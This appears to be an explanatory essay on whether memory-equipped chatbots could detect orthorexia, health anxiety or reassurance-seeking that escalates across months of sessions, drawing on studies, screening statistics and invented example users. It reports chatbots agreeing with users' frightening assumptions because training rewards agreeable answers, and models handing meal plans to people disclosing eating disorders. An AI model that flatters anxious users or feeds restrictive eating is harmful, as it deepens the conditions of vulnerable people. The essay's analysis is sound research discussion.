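# Recognizing Escalating Obsessive Health Behavior Across Many Chatbot Conversations

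## Why the pattern can be invisible in any one conversation

Many people ask the same chatbot about food, symptoms and personal safety for months. For some of them, the questions reflect a worsening problem. It may be orthorexia, a preoccupation with healthy or pure eating that damages health or daily life; health anxiety, an excessive and persistent worry about having or getting a serious illness; or paranoia, an unfounded or exaggerated belief that others intend harm. A chatbot that keeps information about its users might be able to detect the change, but it remains unsettled whether it can do so reliably and whether it should try.

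Gwen, an invented user, asks a chatbot one question about food each week for four months. She often mentions in passing something she no longer eats. Six of her seventeen questions follow.

| Week | What Gwen asks | What she mentions having given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is wholegrain bread really better than white? | White bread |
| 4 | Which breakfasts have the least added sugar? | Cereal, flavored yogurt |
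| 7 | How do people get enough calcium without dairy? | Milk, cheese, all yogurt |
| 10 | Which fish has the least mercury? | Tuna, red meat |
| 13 | How do I politely bring my own meal to a friend's dinner? | Food that other people cook |
| 16 | Can you suggest three dinners from rice, zucchini, eggs and olive oil? | Nothing |

By week 16 those four foods are most of what Gwen eats. She does not mention this, and nothing in her message would lead anyone to ask.

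Each question is ordinary on its own. Pregnant women ask about mercury because their doctors tell them to. People with allergies take their own food to dinners, and people who have put off shopping wonder what to make from rice and a zucchini. The right reply each time is short and accurate. It may also help the diet shrink, since a ranking of fish by mercury gives Gwen a reason to drop the fish at the top. The problem appears across the series of questions, as Gwen cuts out foods over four months and adds none back.

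Even the whole series of sessions does not show whether the behavior is obsessive, because someone who cooks for a housemate with a milk allergy, or who is following a trial diet on a doctor's orders, could type much the same six questions. Their sessions would be a matched harmless history, a series that resembles a worrying one but has an innocent explanation.

### What the chatbot has in front of it

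A session is one conversation between a user and a chatbot. The language model behind the chatbot writes each reply from the text that the company's software supplies, which includes at least some standing instructions and the messages of the current session. When Gwen opens a new session, the message history is empty. If the chatbot has no other source, all it has from her in week 16 is one line about rice, zucchini, eggs and olive oil. Even a very capable model cannot connect that line to the mercury or the dairy.

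Persistent memory is information a chatbot keeps from earlier sessions and can use in later ones. Its forms differ in how much they preserve. A stored note that reads "avoids dairy" would help with recipes but would lose the fact that Gwen drank milk two months earlier. Users can also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can create memories from health sessions, and that users can prevent this by turning memory off or using Temporary Chat. A person who divides her questions between two companies' chatbots leaves each with only part of the record.

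The food questions are also scattered among conversations about other things, such as emails, code and homework. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 ChatGPT sessions from 766 people, an average of about 244 each. Seventeen sessions about food would be 7 percent of a history that size.

### What earlier sessions add

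Earlier sessions can change how a later one is judged. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, asked ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories. They received 202,590 sessions from 1,252 people, and 15,555 of those sessions were about health. Another language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored the safety of ChatGPT's replies twice, first with only the recent messages from the same session, and then with a profile of the user added, which the researchers had compiled from earlier sessions.

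Without the profile, between 21 and 26 percent of health sessions in each country were rated high-risk. With it, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four sessions that had looked safe alone were rated unsafe for the person asking. Fitness sessions, which had looked among the safest, became some of the riskiest, because a practice like fasting carries little risk for a healthy adult but serious risk for someone with an eating disorder. The person may have disclosed the disorder several sessions earlier.

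This applies only partly to Gwen. The scores are a model's ratings of replies, not observed harm, and the researchers recruited paid donors through a crowdsourcing site. More importantly, the profiles held lasting facts about a person, with duplicates removed. That format works for a fact like "has an ulcer" but not for a habit that is getting stronger, because a worry that comes up once can leave the same entry as one that comes up forty times.

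Sehgal and colleagues come closer to describing this pattern. Their participants also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on recent symptoms of depression, and 195 of the 766 scored 10 or more, the threshold for at least moderate symptoms. On average, 5.7 percent of the higher scorers' sessions were about mental health, compared with 3.1 percent for everyone else. Among participants with six or more active months, the higher scorers also had more months in which the subject took up an unusually large share. ChatGPT suggested professional help to both groups at nearly the same rate, in 16.9 and 16.0 percent of their health and mental-health sessions. The researchers write that a user who discloses more and keeps coming back "may look ordinary on a per-turn basis" while the pattern is visible across the history.

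The study measured depression rather than orthorexia, and each participant filled in the questionnaire only once, about the previous two weeks. It therefore compares people who were doing worse with people who were doing better, and cannot show one person's decline over time.

### Screening and diagnosis

Even if a chatbot had flagged Gwen's history, it would not have diagnosed her. In a diagnosis, a clinician examines one person, considers other explanations and names a condition. Screening quickly tests a large number of people, most of them well, to find those who should be examined more closely. Even the PHQ-8 measures only how severe someone's symptoms are, and Sehgal and colleagues note that it is not a diagnosis. Software that reads chat histories is even further from a diagnosis, because nobody has asked the person any set questions.

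The base rate is the share of a population that has a condition. A screening test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which falls as the condition gets rarer, even if the test stays the same.

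Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict, from the language in chat histories alone, which participants had scored 10 or more on the questionnaire. At its default setting, their best model had a sensitivity of 49 percent and a positive predictive value of 34 percent. About 25 percent of all participants had scored that high, so the model's flags were only modestly better than picking people at random. The researchers judged the model too weak for screening.

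### How many people ask chatbots about health

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, which OpenAI published in January, gave a figure of over 230 million. Both counts are OpenAI's own and include everything from lab results to exercise routines.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34 percent of whom use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 18 percent to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. A February survey by Pew Research Center (2026) listed diet and fitness separately from medical advice, and no more than a quarter of adults reported either use.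 The health policy organization KFF (2026) found that 29 percent of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years earlier.

Logs of actual use also show that health is a common subject. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT sessions from an opt-in panel of US adults between July 2025 and June 2026. Health and medicine was the main subject of 10.2 percent of sessions, more than any of the other 27 subjects, and a broader count that includes emotional support reached 22 percent. Forty-nine percent of the panel had at least one session that dealt with health. Health's share of sessions was highest at around five and six in the morning.

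None of these figures measures how many people return for months with the same fear, which is the number that would matter most here. KFF's figure for monthly users comes closest, and presumably most of those users have ordinary questions. But even one percent of 300 million people is three million, whether they need help or a detector flags them by mistake.

### The argument for watching

The case for having an assistant look out for histories like Gwen's rests on four premises.

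1. The record of sessions holds evidence of worsening that no single session shows.
2. An assistant can tell such a record from harmless histories with tolerably few errors.
3. Using the record this way respects the person's privacy.
4. Some response helps more than saying nothing.

If all four are true, the assistant should watch for such patterns and act on them.

The premises depend on one another. The number of errors we can tolerate depends on what the assistant does after a flag. Mistakenly telling Gwen that she may have an eating disorder would do much more harm than asking her how eating has been going lately, which would take only a moment of her time. The loss of privacy likewise depends on how much of the record the software has to read before it can detect anything.

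A skeptic can challenge the premise about evidence by arguing that a record of someone's questions doesn't show what they do. Gwen might ask about diets she never follows, or get worse without mentioning it.

A user whose health questions are becoming obsessive is hard to tell apart from other users because many people have innocent reasons for asking a long run of health questions. OpenAI estimated that US users sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare in October 2026 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*). In the four countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, only 46 to 64 percent of health sessions clearly concerned the user's own health.

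The privacy objection is that people typed their health details to get an answer and did not ask anyone to assess them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an analysis of 179,057 ChatGPT sessions, found explicit personal health information in 21 percent. Diets, workout logs, sleep tracking and supplement schedules were the second-largest type, so a detector for orthorexia would scan some of the most common personal material in the logs. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29 percent of Americans who use chatbots for health are extremely or very comfortable sharing such information, while 26 percent are not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

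An assistant that remembers a person may still answer her badly, in which case silence could be better. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran 14,256 simulations based on the real chatbot histories of 22 people. They inserted a crisis of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety halfway through some runs, left the others without one for comparison, and studied how an assistant with memory handled later sessions. The assistant often recommended steps before the simulated person was ready, especially when recovery had stalled, and frequently left out the follow-up and planning that clinicians expected.

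## Orthorexia and careful eating

The American physician Steven Bratman coined the word orthorexia in 1997, from the Greek for "right" and "appetite". In his essay *Health Food Junkie* (1997), he recalls cooking and farming organically at a commune in upstate New York. He was still recommending better diets to nearly all his patients when he wrote it, but he worried about people who had started a diet for a good reason, such as an illness or a wish to feel better, and had then let it take up more and more of their day.

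Bratman later divided the process into two stages, of which only the second is a disorder. In the first, a person chooses a healthy diet, perhaps with some odd ideas about food. Most of the disagreement about orthorexia concerns how to tell the two stages apart.

### The proposed criteria

In 2016 Bratman and Thomas Dunn proposed formal criteria, which Brytek-Matera, Czepczor-Bernat and colleagues (2018) reprint in *Strict health-oriented eating patterns (orthorexic eating behaviours)*. The first criterion is an obsessive focus on healthy eating, with exaggerated distress about foods the person considers unhealthy. It has three signs:

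- The person is preoccupied with diet, or behaves compulsively about it, in the belief that this brings the best possible health.
- Breaking a self-imposed food rule causes fear of disease, a feeling of impurity, or bad physical sensations, along with anxiety and shame.
- The restrictions escalate over time, and may come to remove whole food groups or add "cleanses" (partial fasts).

The second criterion is harm in any of three forms: malnutrition or another medical complication; distress or trouble in social life, school or work; or self-worth that depends too heavily on keeping to the diet. Escalation is the most important sign for a chatbot with memory.

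A larger group tried to settle the definition six years later. For *A consensus document on definition and diagnostic criteria for orthorexia nervosa* (Donini, Barrada and colleagues, 2022), 47 specialists from 14 countries voted on 67 statements over several rounds and kept the 27 that at least 75 percent accepted. In their definition, a person with orthorexia is strongly preoccupied with eating, follows rigid self-imposed rules, and spends excessive time planning, obtaining, preparing or eating food. The resulting diet is unbalanced and damages health and quality of life. Symptoms should have lasted six months before diagnosis, or three if the harm is severe, though the panel admitted that this threshold was arbitrary.

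Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes orthorexia. A March 2026 review, *A COSMIN-based systematic review of the measurement properties of cross-cultural versions*, still found no agreement on the criteria or on whether orthorexia is a separate disorder. Juan Ramón Barrada sat on the consensus panel's steering committee, but Barrada and Meule (2024) argue in *Orthorexia nervosa* that the panel's document added little, partly because much of the research behind it used a questionnaire that does not work.

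### Conditions and diets that look similar

A person with anorexia wants to lose weight or keep it low, and judges themselves by weight and shape. In orthorexia, the aim is health, self-worth depends on obeying the food rules, and any weight loss is a side effect. Donini and colleagues draw this distinction but accept that orthorexia can come before, alongside or after another eating disorder. Someone with anorexia may take up "healthy eating" as a more acceptable way to keep restricting food, so talk of clean food in a chat log doesn't rule anorexia out.

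People with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually experience their obsessions as intrusive and try to suppress them, whereas people with orthorexia tend to think their ideas about food are correct and don't want to be rid of them. People with orthorexia often complain about what happens when they break a food rule rather than about the rule itself. They would be more likely to ask a chatbot how to recover from eating a slice of pizza than whether avoiding pizza has gone too far.

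Prescribed diets do not count as orthorexia unless the person goes well beyond standard medical advice. Restrictions that come from religion, culture, personal values or lack of money do not count either. A Muslim who fasts during Ramadan and a vegan who objects to killing animals may both follow strict rules, but not because they fear the food is unhealthy.

Orthorexia is harder to judge in athletes. The panel listed competitive sport and frequent hard exercise among the factors that may accompany it, but only 75.9 percent agreed, the lowest figure for any statement the panel kept. A runner who weighs her pasta before a marathon is probably following a training plan. If she can't stop weighing food after the race, or panics when a restaurant serves the wrong kind of rice, the plan no longer explains her behavior.

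### Why the prevalence figures disagree

The base rate of orthorexia is unknown, mainly because the ORTO-15, a questionnaire used to screen for it, has produced very different estimates. Lorenzo Donini, the consensus document's first author, published the questionnaire with colleagues in 2005. It has 15 questions, each worth one to four points, and a score below 40 suggests orthorexia. It flagged 6.9 percent of participants in the first study and, according to *Investigating the structure of ORTO-15*, between 41.9 and 88.7 percent in later studies.

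The scoring helps to explain this. Tom is an invented man who likes good food, isn't anxious about it, and never eats alone. These are his answers, with the questions shortened:

| Question | Tom's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pays attention to calories? | Never | 1 |
| Feels confused in food shops? | Never | 1 |
| Has worried about food in the last three months? | Never | 4 |
| Lets worry about health guide food choices? | Sometimes | 3 |
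| Puts taste above quality? | Sometimes | 2 |
| Would pay more for healthier food? | Often | 2 |
| Worries about food for over three hours a day? | Never | 4 |
| Allows himself lapses? | Sometimes | 2 |
| Thinks mood affects his eating? | Sometimes | 2 |
| Thinks eating only healthy food raises self-esteem? | Sometimes | 3 |
| Thinks healthy food changes his lifestyle? | Sometimes | 3 |
| Thinks healthy food may improve his looks? | Often | 2 |
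| Feels guilty after lapses? | Never | 1 |
| Thinks shops also sell unhealthy food? | Always | 1 |
| Eats alone? | Never | 4 |
| **Total** | | **35** |

Tom scores 35, so the ORTO-15 flags him. He loses points for knowing that shops sell unhealthy food and for being willing to pay more for better food. Even more strangely, he gets the most orthorexic score on the guilt question because he never feels guilty. If he often felt guilty, he would have earned four points there and moved closer to the healthy range.

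In *Does ORTO-15 produce valid data for 'Orthorexia Nervosa'?*, Mitrofanova, Pummell and colleagues (2020) gave the ORTO-15 questionnaire to 50 adults in the UK and asked them to explain each answer. It flagged 64 percent of them. A high figure was to be expected because the researchers had looked for people interested in "clean eating", but they concluded that the ORTO-15 picks up dieting and does not show when dieting has become a disorder. They also cite a study of US college students in which the questionnaire flagged 71 percent, while under 1 percent had both medical problems and trouble with everyday activities because of their diet.

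A 2023 meta-analysis of ORTO-15 studies estimated the prevalence of orthorexia at 27.5 percent. Barrada and Meule point out that this would make it the most common mental disorder. They think measurement error is a more likely explanation, and Tom's score suggests they are right.

Newer scales are better in some ways. The Eating Habits Questionnaire has 21 items in three groups: knowledge of healthy eating, problems linked to it, and good feelings about it. Its developers reported Cronbach's alpha values of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.86 for these groups. Alpha measures how consistently people answer related items, with a maximum of 1. Brytek-Matera and colleagues gave a Polish translation to 120 adults and found values of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.70. The problems group is the most relevant to a disorder, since another group includes an item about having tried to eat more healthily over time, which anyone who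 has taken a doctor's advice could agree with. The Orthorexia Nervosa Inventory is newer still, but Barrada and Meule object that it also counts ordinary care, such as wanting to prepare food in the most healthful way.

Other researchers have tried to fix the ORTO-15 itself. One team tested versions with 15, 11 and 9 items, found that none fitted the data acceptably, and proposed a seven-item version. *Introducing ORTO-R* presents another revision, based on a reanalysis of the original data.

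None of these figures measures how well a scale separates ill people from well ones. Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires comparing the scale with a trusted diagnosis, and orthorexia has none. A chatbot's detector would have the same problem. Its developers could measure how often it agreed with a questionnaire, or with clinicians reading the same sessions, but they couldn't measure its accuracy.

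### What could show up over months

The questions people ask a chatbot about food might show some features of orthorexia, even without a questionnaire, though the evidence for each feature is uneven.

| Sign | How it might appear | Evidence that it belongs to orthorexia |
|---|---|---|
| Foods dropped | Requests for recipes exclude more ingredients each month | In the 2016 criteria, which draw on case histories and people's own accounts |
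| Rules added | Questions about how long to wait between fruit and protein | Researchers describe such rituals |
| Guilt after lapses | A request for a "detox" after birthday cake | 96.6 percent of the consensus panel agreed, but studies of distress conflict |
| Meals with others avoided | A request for an excuse to miss a dinner | In both sets of criteria; surveys find small effects on social life |
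| Weight or energy lost | Mentions of loose clothes or constant tiredness | Malnutrition is in the criteria; studies find no consistent link with body mass index, and tiredness is an inference |

The right-hand column concerns orthorexia in people, so every row relies on the inference that these signs would also appear reliably in chat logs. How the signs develop is also uncertain, because Donini and colleagues found no long-term studies of the physical harm, and the evidence of escalation, which would be most useful to a chatbot, comes mainly from clinicians' descriptions and people's own accounts.

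The foods a user stops eating would be the easiest sign to detect but probably the least informative, since people give up foods for many harmless reasons. Signs of fear or guilt would be more informative. For example, a user who calls ordinary bread "toxic" and asks how to get it out of her body has revealed something about why she avoids it. A chatbot would still have to avoid relying on single words, because food companies use "pure" and "clean" in advertising.

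### How language models answer food questions

A chatbot that fails to notice the problem may also make it worse. To study this, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, wrote 11,712 prompts, each combining a statement about the user with a request. Some statements were neutral, such as a wish to eat clean. Others disclosed an eating disorder, with orthorexia as one of six terms used, or misled the model, for example by claiming that the user was a doctor. Each request was for a meal suggestion or for permission to eat something.

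The researchers sent every prompt to three small models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specializes in eating disorders, rated 268 of the replies. The clinician judged all 60 full refusals safe, but only 93 of the 208 replies that gave advice (44.7 percent). Some replies recommended a specialist and then supplied a meal plan.

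When both the statement and the request in a prompt were neutral, the clinician rated 15 of the 69 replies unsafe. This is the most relevant result for someone like Gwen, who never mentions a disorder. But the clinician applied a strict standard, under which a reply failed if it could plausibly sustain restrictive or compulsive eating in a vulnerable person. Many such replies would not harm most people who asked.

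Llama fully refused 59 percent of prompts that mentioned orthorexia, compared with 73 percent of those that mentioned anorexia. Qwen fully refused 48 and 58 percent, respectively, while Gemma refused about 90 percent of both. The researchers also counted diet-culture terms, which they treat as a sign of "food noise", meaning persistent and unwanted thoughts about food. When a user disclosed a disorder and then made an ordinary request, 86 percent of Gemma's replies about orthorexia contained these terms, compared with 32 percent for anorexia. For both disorders, almost all of Qwen's replies and about half of Llama's contained them.

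Pucci and colleagues suggest that orthorexia is hard for models because it is closely associated with things that sound good, like health and purity. That is plausible, but the word counts are weak evidence for it. The list includes "fresh", "whole" and "instead of". Qwen refused almost half of the orthorexia prompts, yet about 99 percent of its replies contained a listed word, so nearly all of its refusals must have contained one too. A warning can therefore count the same as a recipe. The clinician's ratings could separate the two, but the paper does not break them down by disorder.

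The study tested each prompt without earlier messages, so it can't show what happens when someone asks for months. The models date from 2024 and are far smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots. The orthorexia prompts also named the condition, which someone who thinks her diet is simply correct probably wouldn't do.

*From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) comes closer to the long-term problem. Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who work on eating disorders, and sorted the risks of generative AI into seven categories. Most are easy to recognize as harmful, such as advice on hiding symptoms or images that glorify thinness, but the first is ordinary advice about diet and health. Brittany Matheson, one of the clinicians, explained that a donut might be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes and the healthiest choice for someone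 with anorexia. Another expert warned that people with anorexia may turn general information about a normal diet into rules.

The same could easily happen in orthorexia, although none of the seven categories is specific to it. Winecoff and Klyman also note that each exchange can look harmless while the effect builds up, and that a chatbot's memory could let earlier questions shape later advice. These are expert judgments about what might happen. The researchers did not interview people about their own eating disorders or measure how often chatbots cause such harm.

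Users may not correct a chatbot's bad advice themselves. *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025), a Psychiatric Times commentary strongly critical of the industry, cites a ten-day study of 26 patients who used a chatbot built for eating disorders. Some of the chatbot's replies were inappropriate or wrong, and none of the patients questioned the mistakes.

### Two histories

Ines and Paul, both invented, each use a chatbot for five months.

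Ines first asks which vegetables carry the most pesticide. In the second month she stops buying anything in plastic, and in the third she gives up grains because they might contain mold. After eating cake at her sister's birthday, she asks how long the toxins will stay in her body and whether a two-day fast would clear them. By the fifth month she asks how to politely stop eating with friends and why she is always cold.

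Ines shows all three signs of Dunn and Bratman's first criterion: preoccupation, fear after a lapse, and escalating restriction. The evidence of harm is weaker. Avoiding friends' dinners suggests her social life is shrinking, but feeling cold might come from eating too little or from a badly heated apartment. Five months is also short of the panel's usual six. The definition gives good reason for concern, but it doesn't establish that she has orthorexia.

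Paul has just learned that he has celiac disease, in which gluten from wheat, barley or rye triggers an immune reaction that damages the small intestine. The treatment is a strict, lifelong gluten-free diet. He gives up bread, then beer, then soy sauce. He asks whether a shared toaster can contaminate his food, and how long he will feel ill after eating breaded fish by mistake. He takes his own meals to friends' houses and mentions that he has lost weight.

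Paul shows nearly every sign in the table, but his reason for restricting food differs from Ines's. All his restrictions follow from one medical rule, and once he has learned which foods contain gluten, he has little left to remove. He also asks for replacements, such as pasta made from rice. The panel's exclusion for prescribed diets covers him, so his sessions serve as a matched, harmless comparison for hers. If he hadn't told the chatbot about his diagnosis, though, it would have to guess his reason or ask him.

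The diagnosis would not necessarily explain later restrictions, either. The panel agreed that a prescribed diet can lead to orthorexia, and that a medical condition does not explain restrictions beyond those it requires. Suppose that in month six Paul gives up dairy, then corn, then all fruit, without advice from a doctor. A stored note that he has celiac disease would still explain his worry about the toaster, but not why he gave up fruit.

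## Health anxiety and repeated reassurance

Severe health anxiety, unlike orthorexia, has official diagnoses. The DSM-5 replaced the diagnosis of hypochondriasis with illness anxiety disorder and somatic symptom disorder. Someone with illness anxiety disorder has worried excessively for at least six months about having or getting a serious illness, and has mild physical symptoms or none. Someone with somatic symptom disorder has moderate to severe symptoms and worries about them excessively or spends excessive time on them.

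This boundary may not mean much. In *Illness Anxiety Disorder*, Kikas, Werner-Seidler and colleagues (2024) review the research and report few differences between health-anxious people on either side of the boundary. They also describe their own study of people with illness anxiety disorder, in which 25 percent frequently sought medical care, 14 percent avoided it and 61 percent alternated between the two. Someone too frightened to see a doctor might still ask a chatbot.

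Health anxiety overlaps with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people try to relieve the distress of their obsessions with repeated acts called compulsions. Obsessions can concern almost anything, such as having hurt a stranger, while health anxiety centers on illness. In *Optimal Cut-Off Points on the Health Anxiety Inventory*, people with severe health anxiety scored higher on the inventory, on average, than people with OCD, who scored higher than healthy people. But some people with OCD also fear disease, and they might ask a chatbot the same questions as people with health anxiety.

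Justified worry is a separate case. *Relationship between Health-Anxiety and Cyberchondria* gives the example of someone who has had heart attacks and fears another. Whether a worry is excessive depends on the actual danger, so a chatbot can't judge it from the wording of a question without also knowing what the person's doctors have found.

### How common it is

Kikas and colleagues estimate that health anxiety affects 2.1 to 13.1 percent of adults in the general population and 7 to 19.9 percent of people in medical settings. Surveys that rely on a questionnaire alone can give much higher figures. *The Prevalence of Illness Anxiety Disorder Among Adults in Taif City* (Abdulaziz, Alharthi and colleagues, 2024) used an online questionnaire and reported that 25.3 percent of 415 Saudi adults had illness anxiety disorder.

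The Short Health Anxiety Inventory has 14 items about the past week, each scored from zero to three. It can be very accurate in the right setting. In *The 14-item short health anxiety inventory (SHAI-14) used as a screening tool*, Österman, Axelsson and colleagues (2022) compared inventory scores with diagnostic interviews of 1,729 patients at a Stockholm psychiatric clinic, 471 of whom had clinically significant health anxiety. At a cut-off of 22 points, the inventory had a sensitivity of 93 percent and a specificity of 85 percent.

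The best cut-off depends on who is answering. The researchers recommended 18 points for distinguishing patients with health anxiety from 85 healthy volunteers, and 29 for a population in which few people have psychiatric disorders. But the patients with health anxiety averaged 30 points, so a cut-off of 29 would probably miss many of them.

The study may also overstate the questionnaire's accuracy, because the clinicians who interviewed the patients could see their scores. It had no comparison group of people with a serious physical illness, who might worry just as much for good reason.

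### Why relief strengthens the asking

Colin, an invented user, has a mole on his forearm that a dermatologist has examined and told him is benign. The cognitive-behavioral account, the most widely tested theory of health anxiety, would explain in five steps what happens next.

1. The mole itches under his sleeve.
2. He takes the itch as a sign of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.
3. He asks a chatbot whether a benign mole can itch.
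4. The chatbot explains that it can, and he feels better.
5. By the next evening he wonders whether he described the mole properly, and the itch worries him again.

The relief in step four makes step three more likely next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which people tend to repeat an act that has removed something unpleasant. Colin's fear drops within seconds of asking, so he gets into the habit of asking when he is afraid.

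Asking also keeps him from learning that he can stand not knowing. If he had left the question alone, the fear might have faded by itself, but because he asked, he credits the answer for his relief. Kikas and colleagues call such acts safety behaviors, and explain that they reduce distress in the short term but keep people from finding out that their beliefs are wrong. Checking can even weaken the confidence it is supposed to provide, since checking again means treating the last check as insufficient.

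Kikas and colleagues judge that research broadly supports the parts of this model. Treatment results also fit it. In one meta-analysis, cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to check less and seek less reassurance, reduced health anxiety by about 0.8 standard deviations more than comparison conditions. This is a large effect, but the therapy also addresses frightening beliefs and attention to the body, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from seeking less reassurance.

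### Cyberchondria

Cyberchondria is repeated online health searching that raises distress and continues despite its harms. *The Doctor Is In(ternet)* notes that neither the DSM-5-TR nor the ICD-11 lists it as a disorder. Some researchers define cyberchondria as searching that only makes anxiety worse, while others consider it a form of reassurance seeking, which calms people at first but sustains their anxiety later.

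Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, try to combine the two views. They suggest that searching only sometimes brings relief, and that this intermittent reward keeps people searching. Intermittent rewards also keep gamblers playing slot machines.

A review of 25 studies published up to February 2020 pooled seven that measured both cyberchondria and health anxiety, with 3,069 participants in total. The correlation was 0.63, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Statistically, each accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the other. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies found a correlation of 0.62.

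In May 2026, *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety*, by Apostol, Trifu and colleagues, still cited that figure as the evidence for a strong association. A more recent scoping review, *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life*, reports that 61.1 percent of the studies it covered found a link with anxiety, but does not combine their results into a new estimate.

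A strong correlation doesn't show that searching makes people anxious. Anxious people may search more. Difficulty tolerating uncertainty is associated with both anxiety and searching, and may lead to both.

Part of the correlation may come from the questionnaires. The Cyberchondria Severity Scale includes items on distress during health searches and on wanting a doctor's reassurance afterwards. A person with health anxiety would tend to score high on those items whether or not searching had made the anxiety worse.

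Studies that follow people through a search are more informative. Schenkel and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which about 60 percent of participants moved at least once from a likely explanation of a symptom to a serious and improbable one. Participants were more anxious after these searches than after others, regardless of their prior level of health anxiety. *Position* (2025), a paper about overcautious medical answers from language models, cites a study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking their symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt more relieved.

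These results make it plausible that searching can raise anxiety for an evening. To learn whether months of searching make health anxiety worse, researchers would have to follow people over time, as Schenkel and colleagues recommend.

### What a chatbot changes

With a search engine, Colin has to find a page about moles and decide whether it applies to his, whereas a chatbot answers his specific question. If he objects that his mole is darker at one edge, the chatbot gives a new answer that accounts for that, and he can object again.

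Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that chatbots remove the limits people normally meet when they ask for reassurance. A relative who is repeatedly asked to check a mole hesitates, gets tired and eventually refuses. A chatbot replies at any hour, and users can rephrase a question until the answer fits their doubt. It may also accept a user's frightening assumptions, because developers often train models on ratings that reward agreeable answers.

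Embarrassment may make chatbots even more attractive. The IOCDF (2026), a foundation for people with OCD, cites a study suggesting that people turn to others when they want emotional support and to the internet when they feel ashamed or fear judgment. Colin, for example, might ask a chatbot about his mole because he is too embarrassed to show it to his wife a tenth time.

All this remains a hypothesis. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with the learning that treatment depends on, and they expect a model that hedges more to do less harm. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* likewise concludes that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria.

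The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes the largest survey, which covered nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI tools about health had 52 percent greater odds of screening positive for anxiety than those who did not. The survey measured general anxiety rather than health anxiety and, like the older research on searching, can't show whether the anxiety or the questions came first.

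### George Mallon and the users who feel better

The best-known case is that of George Mallon, a 46-year-old man from Liverpool, described in Sage Lazzaro's *The ChatGPT Symptom Spiral* (The Atlantic, April 2026, reposted by HEAL Security). After a routine blood test suggested that he might have blood cancer, Mallon spent hours a day asking ChatGPT about it while he waited for more tests. He estimates that he used it for over 100 hours in ten days.

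The tests showed that he did not have cancer, but he kept asking ChatGPT about symptoms for months. He became convinced that he had another cancer, multiple sclerosis or ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. These conversations prompted him to see several specialists and have MRI scans of his head, neck and spine. He eventually found a mental-health coach, started medication for anxiety and stopped asking ChatGPT about symptoms for seven months, though he later relapsed briefly.

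Mallon blames both the cancer scare and ChatGPT for his health anxiety. Nobody can know how he would have fared with a search engine, but his heaviest reported use came while he had good reason to be afraid. He kept asking after the tests had answered his question, and the disease he feared kept changing. That pattern looks more like health anxiety than the heavy use does.

A recent acute illness may make some people more vulnerable to cyberchondria. Apostol and colleagues surveyed 96 Romanian adults and found that the link between rumination (repetitive brooding) and cyberchondria was stronger in those who had been acutely ill in the past year. This is weak evidence, because the researchers calculated that the study needed at least 166 people.

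Lazzaro also interviewed four therapists who treat health anxiety, including her own. All four had clients who used chatbots for reassurance, and all were concerned. Lisa Levine, a psychologist and one of the four, considers chatbots "even more reinforcing than Googling" because the answers are immediate and personal. But therapists mostly see people who need help, so their experience doesn't show how often chatbots cause trouble for users in general.

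Other people in online health-anxiety groups say AI has helped them enormously by calming them when they could not stop worrying. Psychologists told Lazzaro that these users concern them most, because relief reinforces the habit of asking. They may be right, but under their theory both feeling worse and feeling better after a chat are bad signs, so users' reports of how they felt afterwards can't test it. A better test would be whether users ask less over the following weeks.

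*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) analyzes three years of the first author's ChatGPT use. Pan has panic disorder, which involves sudden attacks of intense fear, and his symptoms often made him fear a heart attack or stroke. He had 87 conversations with ChatGPT about panic and related health concerns, and used it in 31 of 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms.

In one episode, Pan asked whether a blood pressure reading was dangerous, and ChatGPT reassured him. He measured again and reported the new number. ChatGPT answered, but began to ask why he was rechecking. When he wrote that the reading was "finally" 125/79, ChatGPT asked him to stop. He told ChatGPT only then that he had taken more than 30 readings in half an hour. The excerpt ends with ChatGPT's advice to stop, so it doesn't show whether he did.

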